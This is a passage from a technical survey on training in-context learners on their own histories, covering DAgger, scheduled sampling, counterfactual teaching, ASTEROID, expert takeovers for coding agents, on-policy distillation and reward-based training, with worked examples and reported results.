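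Ross and colleagues prove their guarantee by treating training as a game over $N$ rounds. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and its loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is its error rate on the histories that $\pi_i$ produces. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy over the same rounds, chosen with hindsight, and let $\gamma_N$ be the learner's average excess over that. Then

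$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;=\; \epsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

The smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one of the policies has an error rate of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on *its own* histories. The recoverability bound depends on this error rate, so the policy's extra cost is at most $uT(\epsilon_N+\gamma_N)$, where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over.

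The guarantee requires the excess $\gamma_N$ to shrink towards zero as the rounds go on, which is what "no-regret" means. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), any no-regret method will do, so the trainer can use online gradient descent instead of retraining on all the histories collected so far. The average of the $\beta_i$ must also go to zero, or the expert will keep producing part of the histories. Proofs that a method is no-regret usually require a convex loss, and a transformer's loss isn't convex in its weights. The guarantee covers one of the $N$ policies, which may not be the last. And $\epsilon_N$ is small only if some policy in the class performs well on the histories from every round.

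Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*, and was competitive at handwriting recognition. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert exactly.

### A new history with the old answer

With ordinary text, there is no expert to consult, only the next word that somebody wrote. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed a substitute for consulting one in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Training begins with the recorded words as input and gradually replaces more of them with words the model generated. The target at each position is still the next word of the recorded text. The method improved results on several tasks and was part of the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning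 challenge.

Ferenc Huszár objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that the objective is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model that minimises it doesn't reproduce the data distribution. This is because the objective changes the input but keeps the target that went with the original input.

A two-word language makes this concrete. Half of its texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". Suppose the trainer feeds in the recorded first word with probability $p$ and the model's own first word otherwise. When the text is "Los Angeles" and the model happens to generate "New", the target is still "Angeles". Counting the cases in which the input is "New" gives

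$$P(\text{York}\mid\text{New}) = p + \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

With $p=1$, which is ordinary training, the model always follows "New" with "York". With $p=0.2$, it does so 60 per cent of the time. With $p=0$, it learns to ignore the first word, and half of what it writes is "New Angeles" or "Los York".

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports another criticism, that the training signal contains too little information to distinguish a local error from one that an earlier error caused. The captioning result doesn't contradict either objection, because a caption depends heavily on the image. If a picture showed which city the text was about, "Angeles" would be a reasonable target even after a mistaken "New". Most in-context learners have no such input, and the history is their only information about the task.

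Algorithm distillation would have the same problem. Suppose UCB has pulled arm A many times and its next recorded pull is B, because its bonus for B has grown large enough. If the trainer replaces the last pull of A with the model's own pull of B, UCB might now choose A next, but the target would still be B. The recorded payoff for the replaced pull would also be wrong, since it came from A.

### Asking the expert about the new history

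Counterfactual teaching, which Ortega and colleagues propose, changes the target along with the history:

1. Draw a task $\theta$ and reveal it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner reads the history, assigns a probability to each action and samples its own action $a_t$.
3. The expert, who knows $\theta$, names the action $\bar a_t$ that it would take after this history. The learner's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to $\bar a_t$.
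4. The trainer discards $\bar a_t$. The learner's $a_t$ enters the history, the environment responds to it, and the loop repeats.

The loss penalizes the learner only for giving too little probability to the expert's action, not for the action the learner took. Ortega and colleagues also train the learner to predict the environment's responses, using the actual responses as targets.

Training on the learner's own histories, with the expert's answers as targets, prevents self-delusion. The learner acts without knowing $\theta$, so its action probabilities cancel out of the posterior over $\theta$, as they do for any source that acts on the history alone. For each history, the prediction that minimizes the loss is the average of the expert's answers under that posterior, which treats past actions as interventions.

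The effect is large in the earlier example of the five-armed causal bandit. Of the expert's records that begin with arm 3 and negative feedback, 63 per cent continue with arm 3, but the expert would name arm 3 in only 8 per cent of the learner histories that begin the same way.

Ortega and colleagues therefore consider the expert's answers necessary when the expert knows something the learner doesn't, whereas ordinary DAgger only reduces errors on unfamiliar inputs. But their proof requires only that the action probabilities in the history be the same for every $\theta$, so the actions can come from a random policy instead of the learner. This is the same as Lee and colleagues' compliance condition. Counterfactual teaching and the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) therefore have the same ideal model and differ only in which histories the model is trained on.

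Mixing the expert's histories with the learner's distorts the training targets, because the right answer to "arm 3, negative" depends on who pulled the arm. DAgger's first round consists of the expert's own runs. If the second round is the same size and consists of the learner's runs, 23 per cent of all targets after "arm 3, negative" are arm 3, when the correct figure is 8 per cent. After ten rounds, the share falls to about 10 per cent. When the expert has private information, the condition that the average $\beta_i$ must vanish therefore also serves to remove this distortion.

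The alternative is to label each action with who chose it. Ortega and colleagues recommend using different symbols for an action when it is observed and when it is an intervention. That makes learning harder, since three binary symbols have 8 possible histories without the distinction and 64 with it. A chatbot needs the distinction because either the user or the model could have written any given word.

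### Mixing in the model's own histories

Wang and colleagues apply the idea directly to in-context learners, in problems where the trainer can compute the best action. Their procedure has an early phase and a mixed phase:

1. In each early iteration, draw new tasks, let a fixed policy $f$ generate the histories, label every step with the task's best action, and update the model.
2. In each mixed iteration, draw new tasks again, but let $f$ generate only a fraction $\kappa$ of the histories. The current model generates the rest. Label and update as before.

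The procedure sets $\kappa=1/3$, so the model generates two thirds of the later data. It keeps some source histories because running the transformer takes longer. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't accumulate old data.

Each experiment compared two models over 130 iterations with identical settings, except that one switched to mixed data after iteration 50. At every iteration after the switch, that model had lower regret on new tasks than the one that never switched. This held in a linear bandit, in an inventory problem, and in a 20-armed bandit with DPT's own architecture. Regret was averaged over 128 test tasks, but Wang and colleagues trained only one model of each kind per problem, so differences between training runs could account for part of the gap.

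Their theory bounds the model's loss in use. Let $\hat\theta$ be the final weights and $\tilde\theta$ those of the earlier model that generated the self-generated share. Apart from the training loss and the usual statistical terms, the bound contains

$$\kappa\,T\;\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\mathcal P_f,\mathcal P_{\hat\theta})\big] \;+\; (1-\kappa)\,T\;\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\mathcal P_{\tilde\theta},\mathcal P_{\hat\theta})\big].$$

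$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The left-hand distance is between the source's histories and the final model's, and more source data does not reduce it. The right-hand distance is between an earlier model's histories and the final model's, so it shrinks as training converges. Lowering $\kappa$ shifts weight from the left-hand distance, which is large, to the right-hand one, which is small.

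The bound explains why self-generated data helps, but it doesn't predict how much is needed. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a constant in it could be very large for a transformer. It also falls steadily as $\kappa$ falls, whereas in their experiments performance was about the same at three values of $\kappa$ and declined at only one. Lin and colleagues' distribution ratio gives a better match. If the model generates a share $1-\kappa$ of the data, the ratio can't exceed $1/(1-\kappa)$, just as a share of Thompson-sampling histories capped it earlier:

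| Share from the source, $\kappa$ | Upper limit on the distribution ratio | Result in the bandit test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | About the same |
| 33% | 1.5 | About the same |
| 66% | 2.9 | About the same |
| 90% | 10 | Worse |

(The cap applies exactly to the earlier model that produced the data, and approximately to the final one.)

Final performance was similar whether $f$ was a policy that Wang and colleagues designed, UCB, or an equal mixture of the two. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later advised in *OMGPT* that training histories should be representative of those the model will be used on.

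Training on self-generated data can also be unstable. When a model's predictions change the data it will next train on, the problem is called performative prediction, and repeated retraining can oscillate. For example, if an app sends all drivers down whichever of two roads it predicts to be faster, that road fills up, the retrained app sends them down the other, and the cycle repeats. The known convergence guarantees require smoothness and strong convexity, which transformers lack.

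Wang and colleagues reply that the Bayes-optimal predictor is the best one for any mixture of histories, so the target doesn't change as the training data changes. Unlike a traffic app, whose predictions affect which road is fastest, the learner doesn't change which arm is best by pulling arms. They also saw no oscillation in their experiments.

The reply assumes a sufficiently rich model and unlimited data. A smaller model trained only on fresh data could still repeatedly learn and forget how to recover from the same mistake. Once it learned to recover, it would stop making the mistake, which would then disappear from the training data. The model would then forget how to recover and start making the mistake again. Keeping a share of source histories guards against this only if those histories contain the mistake. DAgger's growing dataset is a more reliable safeguard because it retains the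 old mistakes.

Training a learner on histories it produced does not help without suitable targets. Wang and colleagues compared their method with the online decision transformer, which also trains on its own runs but learns to repeat the actions that came before a high total reward. In a two-dimensional linear bandit with new tasks at test time, the online decision transformer did no better than choosing at random. However, it was designed to be tested on the same task it trained on.

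### Learning to search from an expert that never searches

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, introduce a method called ASTEROID for tasks in which the expert knows where something is and the learner has to look for it. In the version for a hidden fact that stays fixed over several episodes, training works as follows:

1. Train an initial student on the expert's runs, with no earlier episodes as context.
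2. In round $k$, draw new tasks and let the previous round's student play $k$ episodes in each.
3. In the same task, let the expert play one episode with full knowledge of the hidden fact.
4. Build training examples from the two. The student's episodes come first, then the expert's episode up to some step, and the target is the expert's next action.
5. Add these to all earlier examples and train the next student.

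In use, the student starts with an empty history and the expert plays no part.

Poddar and colleagues explain the method with three doors, one of which gives a reward. The initial student has seen the expert go straight to each door equally often, so it picks at random in every episode. Its round-1 histories have the form "tried A, no reward". The expert then goes to B or C, whichever has the reward, so the next student learns to avoid A. In round 2 some histories contain two failures, and the expert always goes to the remaining door. The student thus learns to search from the expert's responses to its failures, although the expert itself never searches. The final student needs two episodes on average to find the reward, whereas the initial one needs three.

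The context grows by one episode per round because a student trained only on short histories would forget its early failures and try the same doors again, filling the data with repetitions. With ten doors, there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten attempts, but only 3.6 million without repeats.

In some tasks the hidden state changes within an episode. For example, when a learner in a maze sees only the nine squares around it, its position is hidden and changes with every move. During training, the learner acts until a random step, the expert takes over from the learner's current position, and the learner learns from the expert's remaining actions.

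Poddar and colleagues prove two bounds on how far a student departs from posterior sampling, one for a student trained on fixed histories and one for a student trained on histories it produced. They define the error in an episode as the total variation distance between the student's choice of hypothesis and that of posterior sampling.

- **Fixed histories.** Suppose posterior sampling generated the training histories and the student's error on them is at most $\epsilon$. The argument for the quadratic bound, with episodes in place of steps, then limits the total error over $K$ episodes of the student's own histories to $\epsilon K(K+1)/2$.
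- **The student's own histories.** DAgger's argument yields a student whose average error on its own histories is at most $\epsilon$, so the total is at most $\epsilon K$.

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 40 episodes, the quadratic bound on the total is 8.2 and the linear bound is 0.4. These aren't directly comparable, because $\epsilon$ measures error on posterior sampling's histories in the quadratic bound and on the student's own histories in the linear one. Keeping error small on the student's own histories is much harder. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a student trained on fixed histories must do worse.

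The linear result assumes that the student acts only on what it has observed, that training is no-regret, that there are as many rounds as episodes, and that a wrong choice reduces reward only in its own episode. The last assumption isn't strictly true, because a student that retries door A also learns nothing from that episode, which hurts it in the next. But the retry only delays the search by one episode and loses one reward in total. A bigger gap between theory and method is that the proof evaluates every round's student over all $K$ episodes, while the algorithm collects round-$k$ data from only $k$ episodes.

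A separate theorem shows that the student matches posterior sampling exactly on the histories the data covers, if the model class contains posterior sampling and optimisation is perfect in every round.

### What the experiments compare

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, including versions of Dark Room, mazes, a search for objects in a simulated house, and robots with limited sensing. Most results are averages over three training runs. Given the same number of exploration episodes, ASTEROID earned roughly twice the returns of the alternatives.

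In behaviour cloning, the student imitated only the expert's runs. In a task where a robot arm had to pick up a cube using only touch and its last action, cloning with a history succeeded about 48 per cent of the time and ASTEROID about 92 per cent. In the maze, ASTEROID succeeded more often and was about twice as fast. These comparisons can't isolate compounding error, because the expert's runs contain no failed searches.

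DPT is a closer comparison because it uses the same kind of privileged labels, and Poddar and colleagues gave it the same architecture and as much data. Its histories came from random interaction, and it had a success rate of about zero on a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to find a hidden goal. Random leg movements hardly ever take the robot to a possible goal, so the histories contained almost no information about where the goal was. The histories aren't the only difference, though, because ASTEROID takes its training questions from the expert's runs, while DPT samples situations at random.

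The reinforcement-learning methods learned from reward, some with help from the expert. On the robot tasks, ASTEROID needed up to about 100 times fewer steps in the environment than they did. In one task, a robot with only a wrist camera had to find a peg and insert it in a hole. Reinforcement learning reached 10 per cent success after about 100 million steps, which took four days, and ASTEROID reached about 78 per cent. Training the expert took about eight more hours. On a 5-by-5 Dark Room, reinforcement learning was competitive with ASTEROID. Reinforcement learning also trains on the learner's own histories, so this comparison shows how much an expert's answers help compared with a reward signal but gives no evidence about where the histories should come from.

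Poddar and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm with no camera or touch sensor. The robot had 20 seconds to lift a cube placed somewhere in an area of 10 by 2 centimetres, and it could detect a failed grasp only because its gripper closed all the way. After a failed grasp, the behaviour-cloned policy went off course, while ASTEROID's kept trying other places. Each method had ten trials with the same cube positions, and ASTEROID's success rate was 40 per cent higher, presumably meaning four more successes. With so few trials, a gap of four could be luck, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 or more whatever the two totals were.

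### Why single-step answers can make things worse

DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning in the robot tasks, even though it trains on the learner's own histories. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's single-step labels.

A student starts in the middle of a corridor with a door ten steps away in each direction and a reward behind one of them. Nothing along the way indicates which. The expert knows which door is correct and walks straight to it. A student cloned from the expert's runs picks a direction at random and keeps going, because every recorded run that started left continued left, so it reaches a door in ten steps. Under DAgger, the expert instead gives the correct direction at every position the student visits. Wherever the student stands, that direction is left in half of the tasks and right in the other half, so the student learns to choose at random at every step.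 A random walk takes 100 steps on average to reach either door.

All of those labels are correct, and so is the student's uncertainty, since its history contains no evidence about the doors and it doesn't treat its own steps as evidence. Like the seller whose price never changed, it fails because predicting the best action accurately isn't the same as exploring well. The cloned student, by contrast, commits to a direction because it treats its first step as informed.

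ASTEROID keeps that useful commitment within an episode by training the student on the expert's complete runs, so the student learns to follow one guess to the end. In later episodes, that run is part of the student's own context, and ASTEROID removes the harmful inference by training the student to learn only from the run's outcome. Lee and colleagues prescribe the same division in their theory for tasks with states.

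The drawback of the version with a fixed hidden fact is that the student trains on its own behaviour only in earlier episodes. Within the current episode, it learns from the expert's path, as in behaviour cloning, so a mistake partway through could lead to situations that the data doesn't cover. The linear bound doesn't account for such mistakes because it treats a whole episode as a single choice. In the version for changing hidden states, the expert takes over from situations that the student has reached, which provides some of the missing coverage.

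This problem didn't arise with DAgger on Swamy and colleagues' robots because the robots didn't have to search for their target speed, so committing to a guess had no benefit.

### Necessary or only more efficient

The evidence so far supports the claim that training on the learner's own histories is an efficient way to get suitable data, but not that it is necessary. If the expert's actions reveal private information, the expert's own records aren't enough, and the trainer needs the expert's answers to histories whose actions didn't depend on that information. By Lee and colleagues' theorem, another agent without that information could produce those histories just as well, provided that they cover what the learner will meet.

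If the source acts on the history alone, the learner doesn't have to be trained on histories it produced. In Laskin and colleagues' grid tasks, a model trained by algorithm distillation learned from recorded histories how to search, and then acted on its own for thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that adding self-generated histories gives lower regret for the same number of iterations. They don't show whether the model trained only on source data would have matched that regret with more training or a better mixture of sources.

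Self-generated histories are hardest to replace when the model is too small to be accurate on every history. It must then give up accuracy on some histories to gain it on others, and its own runs show which ones will matter. Those runs also contain mistakes that no one would think to simulate, such as the same slip repeated many times in a row. Both are reasons to expect a substantial advantage in practice, but a well-chosen outside source might still do the same job.

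One of Poddar and colleagues' comparisons supports this. For the object search in a simulated house, they wrote a program that visited the possible locations in a fixed order until it found the object, and they trained a transformer on 5,120 of its recorded runs. The transformer never trained on a history of its own. Poddar and colleagues treat its performance as an upper limit for the task, and ASTEROID came close to it. They had only one training run for this environment, and writing the program required a list of every possible location.

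## Who can say what to do on a learner's own history, and at what cost

A trainer can collect a learner's own histories by letting the learner act. Finding the right action at each step is harder, because the source never produced those histories and its records don't include the right actions for them.

Lin and colleagues allow for several kinds of expert. An expert can use only the history so far, as UCB does, or it can be given the task, as in the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). It can also estimate the best action from the finished history, including later steps. Such an estimate requires neither a formula for the source nor knowledge of the task, but it depends on which policy collected the history. Suppose a learner pulls arm B a hundred times and never tries arm A. An estimator that picks the arm with the highest observed average will label every step B, and training on those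 labels will teach the learner to latch.

### Answers that cost almost nothing

A trainer can apply UCB's formula to any sequence of pulls, including sequences that UCB would never produce. Labelling a 100-pull history with ten arms takes about a thousand evaluations of the formula. UCB also chooses arms from the history alone, so its labels don't depend on information that the model lacks and could infer incorrectly.

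Few tasks outside bandits have such a formula, but an answer key can also supply the correct action. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, trained a model to retrieve, one at a time, the passages needed to answer a question. Each search takes the question and the passages found so far as input, so a wrong passage stays in the input for later searches, as a bad pull stays in a bandit learner's history. The trainer knows all the right passages for each training question, so the target after any history is the earliest right passage still missing, however many mistakes the history contains.

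The wrong passages themselves did harm. On histories with at least one mistake, a model trained only on correct histories found a missing passage 20.8 per cent of the time, which rose to 32.1 per cent when Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from its input. The wrong passages hardly affected a model trained partly on its own histories, whose rate rose only from 33.1 to 35.3 per cent when they were deleted.

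Qiu and colleagues also varied half of the training histories and kept the other half correct:

| The other half of the training histories | Questions with all the evidence in the first five passages |
|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6% |
| Correct, with wrong passages inserted | 47.9% |
| The model's own, collected once | 48.4% |
| The model's own, collected again every epoch | 50.5% |

Artificial mistakes gave more than half of the improvement, and the model's own old histories gave only slightly more. But each figure comes from a single training run. The method in the last row averaged 49.3 per cent over five runs, so collecting fresh histories may add closer to one point than two.

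### What it would take to consult a deep reinforcement learner

The source in Laskin and colleagues' grid tasks was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method that stores what it has learned in a network's weights and updates them as experience comes in. Its actions in episode 50 depend on weights that the 49 earlier episodes shaped. To find out what it would do after a history that the learner produced, the trainer would have to train it on that history. Laskin and colleagues didn't attempt this. The procedure and costs below are inferences from how the algorithm works:

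1. Start a new copy of the source network with random weights.
2. Give it the learner's first batch of observations, actions and rewards as if it had chosen those actions itself, and update its weights.
3. Record the probabilities it now assigns to each action in the learner's next situation. These are the target.
4. Continue to the end of the history.

A single pass labels every step, but it repeats all the weight updates of an original training run. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single actor on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 episodes of 50 steps each, or about 205 million steps. Relabelling one learner history of that length per task would require repeating that amount of source training, in addition to the 205 million steps in which the transformer acts. Five rounds would take more than a billion steps, about as many as Laskin and colleagues used to train their RL² baseline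 from reward. Shorter histories would require less computation but would cover only the early part of learning.

The answers might also be poor. A3C's update assumes that its current policy chose the actions, so it doesn't reliably improve the policy when another agent chose them. DQN, the source in the Watermaze task, can learn from another agent's actions. But it trains on random samples from a memory of past steps, so it can give different answers to the same history.

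A learner's history also lacks much of the experience that the source algorithm trained on. In the main grid experiments, A3C learned from 100 actors, and the learner's history replaces only one of them. In the single-actor experiment, the records keep only every tenth episode. A source that trained on the learner's history would improve by one episode's worth of training between consecutive episodes instead of ten, so a model trained on its answers would learn to improve more slowly than one trained on the original records.

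The final network from each source run can output a good action in any state with one forward pass. But it was trained on the task and its weights encode the goal's location, so it is a privileged expert rather than the source algorithm. Networks saved halfway through a run have the same problem, because they may already encode a goal location that the learner's history doesn't reveal.

Privileged experts can label any state but have no need to gather information. ASTEROID teaches the student to search by pairing the expert's answers with the student's failed attempts. As Poddar and colleagues acknowledge, this fails if the information is available only through actions that the expert never takes. Suppose there are a hundred doors, and a note in a side room identifies the one with the reward. The expert goes straight to the right door in every task, so no training target leads to the side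 room. The student will try about fifty doors on average instead of making one detour to read the note.

### Letting an expert take over

A finished language model is easier to consult than A3C because its weights don't have to change with each history. It can read a student's record and continue from there. Lauffer and colleagues used this in December 2025 for on-policy expert corrections, a way of producing training data for software agents:

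1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a turn chosen at random from the first 30, an expert model takes over. The software converts the history to the expert's format but doesn't mention that another model wrote it.
3. The expert continues until it submits a fix. The trainer keeps the run only if the fix passes all the unit tests and the run contains no long repetitive loops.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the input, but the trainer masks them, which means that the loss ignores them.

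In DAgger, the expert provides an action at every turn, and the student then continues. If the expert finishes the task instead, unit tests can check the result, but DAgger's guarantee no longer applies because the expert produced the later part of each history.

The main experiment used a student with 32 billion parameters, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. Lauffer and colleagues measured success on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified:

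| Further training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Takeover data without masking | 31.8% |
| Takeover data without the loop filter | 36.4% |

With roughly equal amounts of data, replacing half of the expert runs with takeover runs fixed 23 more bugs. That is about 1.5 standard errors if one treats the two results as independent samples, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. (Both models faced the same bugs, and a paired comparison might be firmer.)

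Without masking, the student lost nearly all the benefit, presumably because it learned to reproduce its own wrong turns as well as the expert's recovery. DART avoids this problem by keeping mistakes in the input but out of the targets. With a 7-billion-parameter student, however, masking made no difference.

For that smaller student, the loop filter mattered more. It removed only about 8 per cent of the runs, but training without it lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of bugs, from 13.3 to 11 per cent, while training with it raised the rate to 17 per cent. Unit tests don't catch runs with loops because some bugs are so easy that an agent can keep repeating itself and still fix them. Masking already excludes the student's turns, so the harm probably came from loops in the expert's turns. The expert in that experiment was a fairly small open model.

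Lauffer and colleagues also report that later takeovers helped more, but the evidence is weak. Success rates were 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 per cent for takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and the difference between the lowest and highest rates is eight bugs.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared takeovers with a version closer to DAgger. At every turn the teacher names its action, which becomes the target, and a random draw decides whether the teacher's action or the student's is carried out. The teacher acts less often as training goes on. They used two Qwen3 students, a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 466 of the same 500 bugs:

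| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reward alone | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Full teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher takes over | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher's answer at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole history, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Although this trains the student entirely on its own histories, both mixed methods did better. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which a weak student soon gets stuck and the teacher then gives feedback on histories that don't lead to a solution. The methods ranked in the same order for both students, though the last two rows differ by only about a dozen bugs.

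On-policy distillation also requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) calls white-box access. Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, which is enough for the other two methods.

### When the teacher is on unfamiliar ground

UCB's formula works equally well on any history, but if the teacher is a trained network, a student's history may fall outside the teacher's own training distribution. *Backtracking When It Strays* calls this reversed exposure bias. Given the student's text as context, the teacher consistently assigned the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. As the text got longer, the teacher's predictions moved further from those it made on its own text.

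These measurements don't show that the teacher's advice got worse. If $S$ and $T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, then over text $y$ that the student sampled,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\big[\log S(y)-\log T(y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,T) \ge 0.$$

Any two models that differ will therefore show this gap on average, and a good teacher *should* give a mistake a low probability.

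It is more informative to let the teacher finish the student's work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, gave teachers part of a student's solution to a competition maths problem and scored the final answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the teachers to continue from such partial solutions, with a reward for a correct answer, and repeated the test on the same ones:

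| Share of the student's solution supplied | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Some decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that received the student's whole solution could only score what the student scored, about 12 per cent for the first pair and 30 per cent for the second. *O$^2$PD* (2026) found the same decline with another pair of models, and found that the student did better the more of the teacher's solution it received. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline on solutions that the student went on to get wrong, but accuracy on those has to reach zero at full length because the complete solutions are all wrong. Zhang and colleagues add that they can't separate the effect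 of the student's text from that of length without testing teachers on their own partial solutions.

The adapted teachers provide better evidence. They started from the same partial solutions as the original teacher, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy more than doubled when 90 per cent of the solution was supplied. The original teacher had therefore often failed where it was still possible to reach a right answer.

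Students also learned more from the adapted teachers. In on-policy distillation with three pairs of models, the students' average scores rose from 31.5 to 35.3 per cent, from 30.2 to 33.2 and from 42.0 to 42.8. Adapting the teacher requires checkable answers and weights the trainer can change, which rules out Claude as the teacher.

*Backtracking When It Strays* leaves the teacher alone and chooses where it steps in:

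1. After each step of the student's reasoning, compute the geometric mean $V$ of the probabilities that the teacher gives to the student's tokens.
2. Compare $V$ with a threshold $\gamma_0 e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the teacher's uncertainty (entropy) at that point. The threshold is lower where several continuations are reasonable.
3. If $V$ falls below the threshold, look back for the step with the largest drop in $V$ that follows an acceptable step.
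4. Let the teacher continue from just before that drop.
5. Build a training example from the student's text up to the point where $V$ crossed the threshold, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation.

Suppose the threshold is constant at 0.3 and the student's first four steps have values of 0.60, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. The value falls below the threshold at step 4, but the largest drop is at step 3, so the teacher reads only steps 1 and 2 before writing its correction. The student learns to produce that correction after reading all four steps, including its mistakes in steps 3 and 4, which the teacher never reads.

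With a 4-billion-parameter student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the average maths score was 66.6 per cent, compared with 52.8 per cent for ordinary training on the teacher's solutions and at most 59.4 per cent for a method that immediately replaces each rejected step. With a stronger teacher, gpt-oss-120b, the lead over the step-replacement method shrank to 2.5 points.

Removing the backtracking, so that the teacher continued from the flawed text, lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 34.2 to 30.8 per cent, or eight fewer correct answers in 240 attempts. Results on two other tests also fell by three to four points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

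But backtracking scored about the same as on-policy distillation, in which the teacher reads the student's text with all its flaws. With a smaller pair of models, backtracking scored 33.8, 31.7 and 79.0 per cent on the three tests, and distillation scored 32.9, 30.4 and 79.2. Avoiding any harm from the teacher's unfamiliarity with the student's text therefore added little accuracy there, though backtracking used less memory and computing time.

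A privileged expert trained by reinforcement learning, one of the sources of action labels for in-context learners, could have the same weakness. An expert that has only ever walked well may suggest poor actions for a robot that has fallen over.

### Doing without answers

Training on reward removes the need for anyone to label the learner's histories. Moeini and colleagues trace this approach to 2016, when Duan and colleagues introduced RL². Training goes roughly as follows:

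1. Draw a task and let the network act in it for several episodes, keeping its memory from one episode to the next.
2. Adjust the weights to make actions more likely if they led to more reward over the whole run.
3. Draw new tasks and repeat with the updated network.

AMAGO, which Grigsby and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a transformer with a modified form of DDPG, an algorithm that learns to estimate future reward and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Long-context transformers are hard to train this way. Moeini and colleagues report that AMAGO uses several discount rates at once, each giving a different weight to distant rewards, to make learning more stable.

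Under reward training, the learner chooses the actions in its history both in training and in use, so the basic mismatch disappears. Self-delusion disappears too, because the input contains no actions from an informed expert. Reward training also avoids the trap in the pricing example, where a model trained to predict the best price charged 1.50 for ever. That price brings in an expected 0.75 per step in either market. A price of 1 brings in 0.80 per step, averaged over the two markets, and the demand at that price also helps the learner distinguish them.

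One mismatch can return if the learner runs for longer than it did in training. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² on runs of ten episodes in the grid tasks, so if it keeps its memory past the tenth episode, it will again face histories of a kind it hasn't seen.

Another comes from replay. A3C uses fresh experience for each update, but DQN and DDPG store old experience and train on it repeatedly, which saves interaction. The stored histories come from earlier versions of the policy. Those versions knew nothing about the task beyond their own histories, so replay doesn't bring self-delusion back. It does leave covariate shift, because the current policy no longer behaves as the old ones did. (Lauffer and colleagues note the same limitation in takeover runs, which go out of date as the student trains on them.)

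A learner's data can go out of date quickly. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) tracked a student language model during on-policy distillation. After 40 updates, the student had become less likely to produce 99 per cent of the sampled openings from its initial responses, though this counts even tiny decreases. Its divergence from its teacher on those openings was still 0.448, down from 0.774, so it could still learn from them.

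The main burden is the amount of interaction required. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps, whereas their transformer trained entirely on saved histories, which took 205 million steps to produce in the single-actor experiment. Where an expert is available, its answers can reduce interaction far more, as they did for ASTEROID on robot tasks. Software agents typically receive one reward at the end of a long run, and a batch of attempts that all fail gives the usual algorithms nothing to learn from. That may be why reward alone achieved so little in Li and colleagues' comparison, although the reward-only method also had only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods.

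Matching the histories doesn't guarantee that the learner will adapt well to unfamiliar tasks either. In the ten-armed bandit, the good arms were mostly odd-numbered in training. When they were mostly even-numbered instead, RL² failed but the model that had copied UCB coped. This is probably because preferring odd arms earned RL² extra reward in training, whereas UCB treats all arms alike and a model that copies it learns to do the same.
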